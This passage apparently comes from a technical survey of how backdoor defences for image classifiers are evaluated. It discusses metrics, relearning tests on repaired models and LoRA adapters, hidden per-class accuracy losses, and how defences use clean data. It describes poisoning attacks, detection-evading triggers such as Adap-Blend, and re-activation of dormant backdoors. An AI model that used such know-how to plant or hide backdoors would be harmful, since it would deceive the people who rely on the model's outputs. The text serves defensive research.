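Defence A misclassifies 1,000 more of 10,000 clean images than defence B, while B lets through 1,350 of 9,000 attacks, compared with 450 for A. They have the same DER because the formula gives one percentage point of ASR the same weight as one point of clean accuracy. The extra mistakes may be worse for a photo-sorting app, but the extra attacks are probably worse for a door lock that recognises faces.

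Defence C has the highest DER, but its model misclassifies most triggered images, as its RIR shows. Even a useless model that always answers "frog" gets a higher DER than doing nothing, because it never answers "bird", the attack's target class. Doing nothing scores 0.50, so a DER of 0.56 is only 0.06 above having no defence.

The DER also depends on how strong the attack was. If the undefended ASR is 60%, a perfect defence scores only 0.80, so an average over strong and weak attacks partly reflects the strength of the attacks. Because of the $\max$ terms, the DER doesn't penalise a defence for raising the ASR.

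Averaging the ASR across attacks can also hide the ones that still work. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger and then trains the model to ignore it, against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The average ASR was 28%, but five attacks had an ASR below 12%, one had 18%, and two clean-label attacks had 81% and almost 100%. A composite score can help to sort a long table, but a reader needs the ASR, clean accuracy and robust accuracy for each attack to judge a defence.

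### Why a high TPR can leave the attack working

In the running example, a filter with a TPR of 90% left an attack that still worked 70% of the time. Those results were invented, but the *DATAELIXIR* comparison lists TPR and ASR side by side and includes real cases where both were high. The comparison dates from 2023, so it is limited evidence about today's best detectors.

With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by the BadNets attack, Spectral Signatures removed 80.28% of the 5,000 poisons and 4.41% of the clean images. The 986 poisons it missed made up about 2.2% of the 44,000 images left, and the model trained on the remaining images had an ASR of 98%. Turner and colleagues needed only about 75 poisons for this kind of attack, so the filter would have had to remove far more to stop it.

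The next table gives more results for the same filter. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images, so about 10,000 were poisoned. The WaNet attack uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger.

| Dataset and attack | TPR | Poisons left (approx.) | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 80.3% | 986 | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 98.0% | 98 | 57.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 94.5% | 550 | 99.5% |
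| Tiny ImageNet, Blended | 94.1% | 586 | 7.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WaNet | 94.1% | 590 | 5.8% |

The three TPRs on Tiny ImageNet are within half a point of each other, but the ASRs range from 6% to over 99%. BadNets had both the highest TPR and the highest ASR of the seven attacks on that dataset. Its ASR is probably high because its small patch looks the same in every image, so a model can learn it from few examples. Subtler triggers seem to need more examples, though how many also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, 98 Blended poisons did more harm than 586 did on Tiny ImageNet.

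The number of survivors matters because the model learns from the poisons that remain, however many the filter removed. With $N$ training examples and a poison rate of $\pi$,

$$\text{poisons left} = (1 - \text{TPR}) \times \pi N.$$

A detector needs a TPR above 85% to leave fewer than 75 of 500 poisons, and above 98.5% to leave fewer than 75 of 5,000. Wu and colleagues found that the ASR after most filtering defences rose with the poison rate, and suggest that the filters missed more poisons as the total grew.

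A defence with a low TPR can still achieve a low ASR. In one CIFAR-10 attack that Zhou and colleagues tested, Anti-Backdoor Learning found only about half of the poisons, but the final ASR was 1%. The method's unlearning step can use the poisons it has found to weaken the effect of those it missed.

An evaluator can make survivor counts easier to interpret by training models on otherwise clean data with, say, 0, 25, 50, 100 and 500 poisons from each attack. The resulting ASRs show roughly how many poisons the attack needs. This doesn't replace retraining on the filtered data, because the poisons a detector misses may have a stronger or weaker effect than a random sample.

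### Whether a low ASR lasts

The ASR measures how one model responds to one trigger at the time of the test. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) cites two studies from 2024 as evidence that a low ASR does not necessarily mean the backdoor has been robustly removed. Riaz and Yu add that an attacker can weaken a backdoor to escape detection and still keep some bias towards the target class.

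In a 2024 study, Min and colleagues tested how quickly repaired models relearn a backdoor. They made four versions of CIFAR-10, each with 5% of the images poisoned by a different attack, then trained a model on each version and applied several defences. They trained every repaired model for five more passes over 1,000 images, of which between one and ten were poisoned. They also retrained a model that had never had a backdoor in the same way. The table shows averages over the four attacks.

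| Model | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| PAM | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |

Before retraining, the model repaired with FST looked as good as the clean model, but its attack success rate then rose to 94%. With exact purification, the rate stayed low after retraining. This method fine-tunes the model on images that carry the real trigger and their correct labels, which a defender normally couldn't do, so it serves as an ideal case for comparison. As a remedy, Min and colleagues propose PAM, which uses a reconstructed trigger and pushes the repaired model's parameters further from those of the backdoored model.

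The test needs a never-backdoored model for comparison, because any model will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned examples. Min and colleagues kept the number small because ten BadNets images would have raised the clean model's ASR considerably too. The test measures how much more easily a repaired model learns the backdoor than a clean one does.

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) shows how narrow the useful range of retraining can be. It tests repairs to LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a language model. With most of the existing repairs tested, one pass over five poisoned examples raised the adapter's attack success rate (ASR) from about zero to between 92% and 100%. A clean base model stayed at 0% after one pass but reached 100% after two, so an evaluator who measured ASR only after the second pass would have seen no difference between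 the clean model and those repaired adapters.

The choice of clean model matters too. An adapter that Fu and Gao had already trained on harmless data reached only 42% after two passes. The number of test prompts also made a difference. After two passes, their own improved repair had an ASR of 25% when tested on 12 prompts, but 43% on 50 prompts with three random seeds.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar test on a model that handles both images and text. Models repaired by pruning regained a high ASR with as few as 50 poisoned examples, while the ASR rose more slowly in models repaired by the paper's method. The comparison included an undefended model but no clean one, so we can't tell whether the ASR rose as slowly as it would in a model learning the backdoor for the first time.

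Even a defence designed to pass this test may do worse in other hands. Zhu and colleagues repeated it on CIFAR-10 with ten attacks:

| Defence | Average ASR before retraining | Average ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| SAU | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| PAM | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU, their own method | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Idealised unlearning with the real trigger | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Harder attacks explain only part of PAM's decline. Against BadNets, which both groups tested with the same type of network, PAM's ASR after retraining was 3.9% in the original study and 58.1% here. Idealised unlearning failed mainly on Refool, which uses reflections as triggers, where ASR rose from 2.6% to 70.8%. Either some of the backdoor remained after idealised unlearning, or Refool is easy to learn from a few examples. Results for a never-backdoored model would help to decide between these explanations, but the table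 doesn't include them.

The other 2024 study looked for traces of the backdoor inside repaired models. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, identified the neurons that respond most to the trigger and compared their activity on poisoned images across models. In each of $L$ layers, let $S_D$ be the similarity between the defended and the backdoored model, and $S_C$ the similarity between a clean and the backdoored model, where 1 means identical. Their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over layers,

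$$\text{BEC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{layers}} \frac{S_D - S_C}{1 - S_C}.$$

The coefficient is 0 for a clean model and 1 for the original backdoored model. Several repaired models scored high even though their ASR was close to zero, so the researchers call their backdoors dormant. However, internal activity similar to the backdoored model's does not prove that an attacker can still use the backdoor. FST scored especially high, perhaps because it resets the final layer and changes the earlier ones less. Only an evaluator can compute the coefficient, since it requires poisoned images and both reference models.

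Zhu, Liang and Wu tested whether backdoors were still usable after a defence by searching for small changes to the trigger that would make it work again. With full access to the models, they raised the average ASR against SAU from 2% to 91%. But the same kind of search also fooled clean models, because small, carefully chosen changes to an image can mislead most image classifiers. Across four combinations of dataset and network, the average ASR was 79% on defended models and 62% on clean ones. When they could only query the models, the averages were 53% and 41%, and on CIFAR-10 with one common network they were 60% and 57%. Most of the success on defended models could therefore occur without a leftover backdoor.

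Min and colleagues noticed the same problem in their own search and added a penalty for changes that also fooled a model repaired by exact purification. The resulting changes still raised the ASR on repaired models by 66 points on average, but had little effect on clean models. They also rarely made models classify images without the trigger as the target class. This is stronger evidence that the repaired models had kept some response to the trigger itself.

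## Measuring what the defence costs: clean accuracy and discarded data

A defence usually changes how a model handles ordinary images as well as triggered ones. Papers measure this effect as the fall in clean accuracy, for instance from 93% before the defence to 91% after it. Whether those two points can be attributed to the defence depends on which model the evaluator uses for comparison.

### Three reference models

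In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran BackdoorBench's defences on pairs of CIFAR-10 models. One model in each pair had learned a BadNets backdoor from data that was 10% poisoned. The other had the same network, training recipe and random seed, but its training data contained almost no poisons. Before any defence, the backdoored models averaged 91.6% clean accuracy and their counterparts 93.7%. After fine-tuning, the averages were 90.6% and 93.6%.

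Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.0 point compared with the undefended backdoored model. Most papers report this figure, which measures how much accuracy the owner of a backdoored model loses by repairing it. The repaired model was 3.1 points less accurate than the clean model, but the attack had already caused about 2.1 points of that loss. An attack does not always lower accuracy. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023), a clean model trained on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, reached 68.5% accuracy, and the backdoored models reached between 68.5% and 69.8%.

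The third comparison is between the clean model before and after the same defence. Fine-tuning lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points, which is how much a defender would lose by fine-tuning a model that had no backdoor. Xu and colleagues call this loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container. The table gives both losses for six defences, averaged over eleven seeds.

| Defence | Loss on backdoored models (points) | Loss on clean models (points) |
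|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 (a gain) | 1.05 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |

NAD trains the suspect model to imitate the internal activity of a fine-tuned copy, and fine-pruning combines pruning with fine-tuning. On backdoored models SAU looks cheaper than NAD, but on clean models it costs eight times as much. If a model has a backdoor with probability $p$, the expected cost of defending it is

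$$(1-p)\times\text{loss on a clean model} + p\times\text{loss on a backdoored model}.$$

At $p$ = 10%, that is 0.5 points for NAD and 2.6 for SAU. On these averages, SAU's figure is lower than NAD's only when $p$ exceeds about 77%.

Abad and colleagues recommend that papers always report clean accuracy with no backdoor present. Xu and colleagues audited six papers that introduced or benchmarked well-known defences, and none of them reported it.

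Average accuracy loss can mislead when a defence, such as Neural Cleanse, repairs only the models it judges to be backdoored. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025), Neural Cleanse found no backdoor in clean models and left their accuracy unchanged. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it raised a false alarm on five of the eleven clean models, and the unnecessary repairs lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on average. A paper on such a defence should report the false-alarm rate and the accuracy lost per false alarm separately.

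The clean model also needs to be checked. BackdoorBench does not accept a poison rate of zero, so Xu and colleagues left ten poisoned images in the data and required an ASR below 5%. With the Blended attack, ten images raised the ASR to between 11% and 16%, so they left only one in for that attack.

### Gains that come from unfinished training

Some papers report that a defence raised clean accuracy, and Xu and colleagues traced several of these gains to a setting in BackdoorBench. Training normally ends with a lower learning rate, which makes updates to the model smaller and usually improves its accuracy. For three of its sixteen attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware), BackdoorBench schedules the first reduction after 100 passes through the data but also stops training at that point, so the learning rate never falls. A defence that fine-tunes such a model largely finishes its training, which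 raises clean accuracy.

To test this explanation, the researchers swapped only the schedules of WaNet and BadNets. The table shows the results for the clean counterparts, averaged over fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD.

| Attack settings | Learning rate | Accuracy before defence | Change after defence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never falls (BackdoorBench's choice) | 91.5% | +1.8 |
| WaNet | Falls gradually | 94.2% | −0.8 |
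| BadNets | Falls gradually (BackdoorBench's choice) | 93.7% | −0.5 |
| BadNets | Never falls | 91.1% | +2.1 |

These models had no working backdoor, so the gains cannot have come from removing one. The paper on another defence, CGD, reports that CGD improved accuracy against WaNet by 3.4 points. When Xu and colleagues reran the CGD code on a clean model, accuracy rose by 2.4 points with the original schedule and fell by 0.4 with the gradual one.

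The problem affects averages over several attacks and claims that a defence improves accuracy, but not rankings of defences against a single attack, because those defences all start from the same model. The DER does not show the problem, since the formula counts any gain in clean accuracy as zero.

### Losses that overall accuracy hides

Even with the right reference model, overall accuracy can stay level while the model becomes much worse at one class. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Baogang Song and colleagues measured the damage class by class. Let $A_c(f)$ be the clean accuracy of model $f$ on class $c$, and let $f^{\text{pre}}$ and $f^{\text{rep}}$ be the model before and after repair. The change for each class and its preservation loss are

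$$R_c = A_c(f^{\text{rep}}) - A_c(f^{\text{pre}}), \qquad D_c = \max(0, -R_c).$$

The loss $D_c$ is zero for any class that stays the same or improves. The change in overall accuracy is $\sum_c w_c R_c$, where $w_c$ is the share of test images in class $c$. This sum can hide a loss in two ways.

Overall accuracy can hide a large loss in one class through dilution. If one of $C$ equally large classes loses $\delta$ points and the rest stay the same, overall accuracy falls by only $\delta/C$. One of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 can therefore lose 50 points while overall accuracy falls by half a point. Overall accuracy can also hide a loss through compensation, where a gain in one class cancels a loss in another. If the model becomes 20 points worse at cats and 20 points better at dogs, and the two classes are equally large, overall accuracy does not change.

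Song and colleagues summarise the class losses with two numbers. The worst-class loss, $D_{\max}$, is the largest $D_c$. The tail loss averages the largest losses. With the losses sorted so that $D_{(1)}$ is the largest, and $k = (1-\alpha)C$,

$$D_{\text{tail}}^{(\alpha)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} D_{(i)}.$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.8, so the tail loss covers the worst fifth of the classes, which is two in CIFAR-10 and twenty in CIFAR-100. If $k$ is not a whole number, the last class counts in part. The tail loss distinguishes a repair that damages one class by 30 points from one that damages four classes by 30, 28, 26 and 24 points, even though both have the same worst-class loss.

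The study tested six repair methods against the BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign). Input-Aware generates a different trigger for each image. The researchers ran each repair three times, using a different clean base set of 5% of the training data each time. From each run, they took the version of the model with the highest overall accuracy among those with an ASR of at most 10%. They looked at individual classes only after making that choice, so the models in the table would have been selected in a conventional evaluation.

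| Dataset and attack | Repair | ASR | Overall change (points) | Tail loss (points) | Worst-class loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | ANP | 5.07% | −1.20 | 8.78 | 15.53 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | Fine-tuning | 1.81% | −0.58 | 7.05 | 13.67 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | ANP | 5.73% | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | ANP | 2.27% | +2.20 | 4.32 | 16.67 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | Fine-pruning | 8.35% | +5.17 | 3.60 | 9.67 |
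| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | D3 | 0.05% | +0.72 | 11.13 | 25.00 |
| GTSRB, Input-Aware | I-BAU | 0.85% | +0.69 | 6.60 | 25.19 |

D3 fine-tunes the model while pushing its parameters away from their backdoored values. Against Input-Aware on CIFAR-100, it left an ASR of 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but accuracy on the worst class fell by 24 to 26 points in each of the three runs. The overall gain is partly due to a weak starting point, since the undefended Input-Aware model was only 63.6% accurate, compared with 69.7% for the WaNet model. Against each of the other two attacks, D3 reduced overall accuracy by more than seven points.

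An evaluator has to check every class, because the class that loses the most accuracy is often not the attacker's target. ANP's loss of 52 points was on the target class, but in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target was not the worst class in any run. Different repairs also damage different classes. Song and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair of methods as the number of classes badly affected by both, divided by the number badly affected by either. The median was 0.22.

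Hidden losses also appeared with two other target classes, two other networks and two clean-label attacks, though the losses varied in size. Weighting every class equally in the overall accuracy did not reveal them. On GTSRB, the equally weighted accuracy held steady or rose in 14 of 16 cases, and all 14 had a tail loss.

Part of any worst-class loss is chance, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. Suppose a repair makes no class truly worse, but in each class turns an average of ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. A typical class's accuracy would then shift by four or five points, and the unluckiest of the 100 classes would lose about 11. Losses of 10 to 14 points are therefore weak evidence of damage, but losses of 25 or 52 points are hard to explain by chance. Running the same repair on a clean model would show how large the worst-class loss is without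 a backdoor, but the study doesn't include this comparison.

### What deleting data costs

A defence that deletes suspect images also throws away clean ones. In *SCR*, Yi Yang and colleagues measured how this affects the final model. Their detector, also called SCR, compares each training image with trusted clean images of the same class. They deleted the images it flagged, retrained from scratch and compared the result with three controls. The figures are averages over several attacks, except those for the full clean data, which contains no attack.

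| Dataset | Training data | Overall accuracy | Target-class accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random removal | 94.58% | 92.55% | 93.56% |
| | True poisons removed | 94.87% | 95.26% | 1.11% |
| | SCR | 94.61% | 92.95% | 0.54% |
| | Full clean data | 94.97% | 92.80% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Random removal | 74.34% | 74.78% | 66.52% |
| | True poisons removed | 74.62% | 89.89% | 0.20% |
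| | SCR | 74.75% | 86.33% | 0.08% |
| | Full clean data | 74.54% | 87.00% | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | Random removal | 62.87% | 67.56% | 59.59% |
| | True poisons removed | 62.98% | 88.22% | 1.12% |
| | SCR | 63.11% | 85.78% | 0.12% |
| | Full clean data | 62.96% | 82.00% | – |

Random removal deletes as many images from each class as SCR did, but chooses them at random. It shows that deleting so much data would not have stopped the attack by itself. On CIFAR-10, it left the attack almost intact. On the other two datasets, the ASR fell to 60–67%. Yang and colleagues had chosen attacks with an original ASR above 80%, so deletion alone weakened some attacks without stopping them.

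However, random removal is a poor baseline for target-class accuracy. When 5% of CIFAR-100 is poisoned with altered labels, the target class contains about 2,500 poisons and 500 clean images. SCR flags roughly 2,700 images in total. Deleting that many at random from this class leaves fewer than 50 clean images, far fewer than SCR leaves.

Removing exactly the poisoned images shows what a perfect detector would achieve, so it separates the accuracy lost to SCR's mistakes from the accuracy lost to the attack. SCR came within 0.3 points of this ideal in overall accuracy, but its target-class accuracy was 2.3 to 3.6 points lower. This is probably because its false alarms are concentrated in one class, since SCR deletes images only from classes it flags as suspicious. Its average FPR was 1.96% on CIFAR-10, 0.43% on CIFAR-100 and 0.23% on Tiny ImageNet. If nearly all the false alarms fell in the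 target class, that class lost about 20%, 43% and 46% of its clean images, respectively.

This may also explain why SCR's ASR was lower than that of the perfect filter. A model trained on fewer examples of the target class probably predicts that class less often, with or without a trigger. The lower ASR is therefore not evidence that SCR removed the backdoor more thoroughly.

Comparing SCR with a model trained on the full clean dataset tests whether losing both the images the attacker altered and those SCR deleted harmed the model. Overall accuracy suggests it did not, since SCR was within 0.4 points of the full-data model on every dataset. Target-class accuracy is harder to interpret. The full-data model did worse than the perfect filter on all three datasets, even though it had more clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, SCR scored 3.8 points higher than the full-data model, but this may be chance,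 because each class has only 50 test images and each image is therefore worth two points.

SCR deleted nothing from unpoisoned data and so did not reduce accuracy, but that result depends entirely on its search for suspicious classes. When Yang and colleagues skipped this search on the poisoned datasets and filtered every class, SCR flagged between 47% and 63% of all clean images. If the search wrongly flags a clean class, SCR could therefore discard around half of that class's images.

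### Comparing defences at equal cost

Wu and colleagues plot each combination of attack and defence as one point, with clean accuracy on one axis and ASR on the other. But most defences can run at different strengths, for instance by pruning more neurons or fine-tuning for longer, and a single point reflects the chosen strength as well as the method. Running each defence at several strengths gives a curve. These invented results show the lowest ASR that two defences reach without exceeding a given loss of accuracy:

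| Accuracy loss allowed | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 40% | 75% |
| 2 points | 25% | 30% |
| 5 points | 20% | 3% |

If one paper reported A at a loss of one point and another reported B at a loss of five, readers could not tell which was better. The curves show that A is better for a defender who can accept a loss of up to two points, and B for one who can accept a loss of five. A curve can omit any setting that another setting beats on both measures. The remaining settings form the Pareto frontier, which *Closing the Gap* (2023) uses to compare defences against attackers who query a model repeatedly, a different threat from backdoors.

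A simpler method is to set a maximum loss of clean accuracy and compare the ASR that each defence reaches within it. Schneider and colleagues stopped any defence that lost more than 2% of clean accuracy. Their attack with 2,000 poisons had an ASR of 80% before the defences and between 70% and 74% after each of the four they tried. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor further when they allowed a larger loss, so their result shows only that the defences fail within the 2% limit. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* allows a loss of 5% and, for a defence that limits the size of a model's parameters, reports the strictest parameter limit that keeps the loss within 5%.

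The budget can affect how large a method's advantage looks. *Fine-mixing* (2022), a paper on language models, allows a loss of 2% to 3% on simple sentiment tasks but about 10% on harder tasks with pairs of sentences. On those harder tasks, every method left a high ASR under a smaller budget. The paper's own method stayed ahead under different budgets, but its lead was smaller under larger ones. An evaluator should choose the budget before seeing the results, or report results for several.

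Song and colleagues did the reverse, capping the ASR at 10% and comparing accuracy. In their main tests, fine-tuning and NAD never met that limit against the Input-Aware attack. A comparison has to list such cases as failures, because leaving them out of an average would favour the methods that failed.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can apply a limit on accuracy loss, but not one on ASR. Xu and colleagues found that ANP lowered the accuracy of clean models by 2.5 points when they chose its pruning threshold using the ASR on test data, and by 6.4 points when they used a rule that ignored the ASR. In a separate experiment, they allowed ANP to lose at most two points of accuracy. It stayed within that limit but left an average ASR of 51% and removed the backdoor from only 3 of 14 models. Pruning a fixed 20% instead removed the backdoor from 5 of 8 models, but lowered accuracy by 7.7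 points and ruined two of the models.

Measuring a defence's accuracy budget from an under-trained model sets the minimum accuracy too low. In the WaNet tests by Xu and colleagues, the backdoored models averaged 90.1% accuracy with BackdoorBench's schedule and 92.7% with the gradual one. A two-point budget would let accuracy fall to 88.1% with the first schedule, but only to 90.7% with the second. Setting the minimum relative to a properly trained clean model avoids this problem.

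A detector's threshold sets its strength, and each point on the curve requires training a new model. It takes less compute to fix the number of clean images each detector may discard and retrain once per detector. The limit should apply to each class as well as to the whole dataset, because 1% of CIFAR-100's training images is 500, the size of an entire class.

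## How defences use a clean base set

A thousand clean images can be plenty for one defence and useless to another, because defences use them differently. Some compare suspect images with them, some retrain the model on them, and one uses them to train thousands of new models. The use determines whether the images need correct labels, must cover every class, or may overlap with the training data, and how many are enough.

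### Rebuilding suspect images from clean ones

The detector SCR uses clean images to estimate what the model's features for a suspect image would be if the image were clean. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records its features (the activations of a late layer) for every training image and every clean reference. For a suspect image labelled "bird" with features $h$, and $K$ clean birds with features $h_1, \dots, h_K$, *SCR* finds the weights $\alpha_j$ that minimise

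$$\Big\| h - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j h_j \Big\|^2 + \lambda \|\alpha\|^2, \qquad \alpha_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1.$$

The second term discourages putting too much weight on a few references. The weighted average $\sum_j \alpha_j h_j$ is the rebuilt image, and the residual $r = h - \sum_j \alpha_j h_j$ is the part of $h$ that the clean bird images cannot reproduce.

A clean bird in an odd pose may also leave a large residual, so size alone is weak evidence. But images with the same trigger should leave residuals that point in the same direction. For each class, SCR fits two Gaussian clusters to the residuals, one centred on zero and the other on a shift $u$ that it estimates from the data. If the shift in one class is far larger than is typical of the others, SCR treats that class as suspicious and scores each of its images by how far the residual extends along $u$. Scoring images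 by the size of the residual instead lowered the average TPR from 99.7% to 70% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.9% to 16% on CIFAR-100.

The references also set the threshold. SCR rebuilds each reference from the others, since otherwise it could rebuild itself perfectly, and scores the residual. If these scores have mean $\bar{s}$ and standard deviation $\hat{\sigma}$, the threshold is

$$\tau = \bar{s} + t_{0.99,\,K-1}\,\hat{\sigma}\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{K}},$$

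where $t_{0.99,\,K-1}$ is the 99th percentile of Student's t distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. If clean scores are normally distributed, about 1% of clean images will exceed this threshold. Conformal calibration would need 99 references per class for the same rate, but it does not assume a normal distribution.

SCR can miss the 1% target by a wide margin, as it did when the researchers had it filter every class instead of only suspicious ones. They suggest this happened because SCR chooses the direction $u$ to fit the suspect images, so those images score higher along $u$ than references that were not used to choose it.

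*SCR* also reports results for 3, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 references per class. The TPR improved with more references until it levelled off at around 30. Larger sets mainly reduced the FPR. The threshold formula probably explains part of this pattern. With 3 references, the threshold is 8.0 standard deviations above the mean, so many poisons can stay below it. It falls to 3.0 with 10 references and 2.5 with 30, but only to 2.4 with 50. More references also cover more of the variety within a class.

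The total size of a clean base set with 30 images per class depends on the number of classes. It is 300 images for CIFAR-10, 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, that is 6% of each dataset's training data.

### Training a model that fits only the poisons

Confusion Training, the detector by Qi and colleagues, gives clean images wrong labels to disrupt the model's ability to recognise ordinary objects. It has three basic steps:

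1. Train a model on the suspect data in the usual way, so that it learns both the ordinary classes and any backdoor.
2. Continue training on two batches at a time, one from the suspect data with its existing labels and one from the clean set with random wrong labels. The second batch gets more weight.
3. Flag every training image whose label the model still predicts.

If $\ell_{\text{suspect}}$ and $\ell_{\text{wrong}}$ are the losses on the two batches, the second step minimises

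$$\frac{\ell_{\text{suspect}} + (\lambda - 1)\,\ell_{\text{wrong}}}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda > 2.$$

A clean frog in the suspect data trains the model to predict "frog", but the mislabelled frogs in the clean set have a stronger effect and train it to predict other labels. Frogs with the chequered square are labelled "bird", and the clean set doesn't counteract this association because none of its images have the square. The model therefore loses its ability to recognise frogs but still classifies images with the square as birds. If the clean set accidentally included images with the square, their random labels would weaken this association too.

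Qi and colleagues draw new wrong labels at every step, because the model could memorise fixed ones. They also exclude the true label from the draw. A model that guessed at random among ten classes would match the labels of 10% of clean images, and each match would be a false alarm. Excluding the true label can push that rate below 10%. They repeat the procedure in rounds, each time dropping the suspect images that the model fits worst, so that poisoned images make up a growing share of the rest.

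The clean images don't need labels, because the method uses an image's true label only to avoid drawing that label by accident, and the first model's predictions are accurate enough for this. The set should still cover every class. If a class is missing, it might remain easy to fit, and its clean training images would then look poisoned.

Qi and colleagues normally use 2,000 clean images for CIFAR-10. When they used only 250, the FPR rose from 2.2% to 12.5% on unpoisoned data and from 3.5% to 21.4% against Adap-Blend, an attack designed to evade detection. The TPR stayed above 92% for ten of eleven attacks and fell to 84% for the other. The smaller clean set therefore mainly made the defence discard more clean images, and models trained on the remaining data still reached over 91% accuracy.

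Factors other than the number of clean images also affect how many poisons a defence catches. In the comparison by *SCR*, Confusion Training caught none of the Adap-Blend poisons on CIFAR-10 with 300 clean images, whereas Qi and colleagues caught 93% with 250. Both used a ResNet-18, so differences in the attack or training settings are more likely explanations.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who has only a trained model can use clean images to search for its trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, look for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign clean images to a given class, and repeat the search for every class. They describe a candidate trigger by a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, whose values between 0 and 1 give the extent to which the pattern replaces each pixel. Adding it to an image $x$ gives

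$$x' = (1 - m)\cdot x + m \cdot \Delta.$$

For each class $t$, the method then solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum |m|$$

over the clean images, where $f$ is the model. The first term is low when the model classifies the altered images as $t$, and the second penalises large patterns. The method adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images.

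Making a clean model classify every frog, ship and truck as a "bird" normally requires changing much of each image. If "bird" is the target of a backdoor, a pattern no larger than the attacker's square is enough. Suppose the smallest pattern for "bird" has size 16, and those for the other nine classes have sizes 72, 80, 85, 88, 90, 94, 97, 103 and 110. The median is 89, and the median distance from it is 8.5. Multiplying this distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, gives 12.6. "Bird" is 73 below the median, so its anomaly index is 73/12.6, or 5.8. Neural Cleanse flags a class with an unusually small pattern if its index exceeds 2, so it flags only "bird" here, as no other class has an index above 1.7.

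All six backdoored models in the original tests had an index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. The reconstructed pattern sometimes differed from the attacker's trigger. For a traffic-sign model with a 16-pixel trigger, the mask had a total size of 14.7 and was in the right place. But for a face-recognition model with a 3,481-pixel trigger, the search found a pattern of size 311 in a different part of the image that also activated the backdoor.

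The search objective doesn't use the images' labels, but the defender needs correct labels afterwards to train the model to ignore the pattern. It matters little whether the images come from the training data, since Wang and colleagues got similar results with training and test images. The number of images matters more, because with too few, the search may find small patterns that rely on peculiarities of those images, and the target class no longer stands out.

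Even a large clean set can't help Neural Cleanse if most classes are targets, because the method compares each class with the median. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts every class to the next one, so no class is unusual. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* that Neural Cleanse only reduced the ASR of such an attack on CIFAR-10 from 85% to 83%.

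### Repairing a model

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean, correctly labelled images. These images don't contain the trigger, so the loss doesn't directly penalise the model for responding to it. The backdoor may fade as the parameters change, or it may persist. When Zeng and colleagues applied fine-pruning with 5,000 clean images, the ASR stayed above 89% for six of seven single-target attacks on CIFAR-10.

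Their own method, I-BAU, adds a simulated trigger to the clean images. Given $n$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, it seeks parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le C} \; H(\delta, \theta), \qquad H(\delta, \theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big).$$

The inner problem looks for a single change $\delta$, no larger than $C$, that does the most damage when added to every image. The outer problem changes the model so that it gives the correct labels despite $\delta$. I-BAU looks for any change that causes errors, whereas Neural Cleanse searches for a separate pattern for each class. I-BAU can therefore be used without knowing the target class or assuming that most classes are unaffected.

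The two levels depend on each other, because altering the model also alters which $\delta$ does the most damage. Zeng and colleagues found that simply alternating between the two problems was slow and erratic over 20 runs. I-BAU instead updates the parameters using

$$\nabla_\theta H + \left(\frac{\partial \delta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta H.$$

The first term is the effect of changing the parameters while $\delta$ stays fixed. The second accounts for how $\delta$ would respond to that change.

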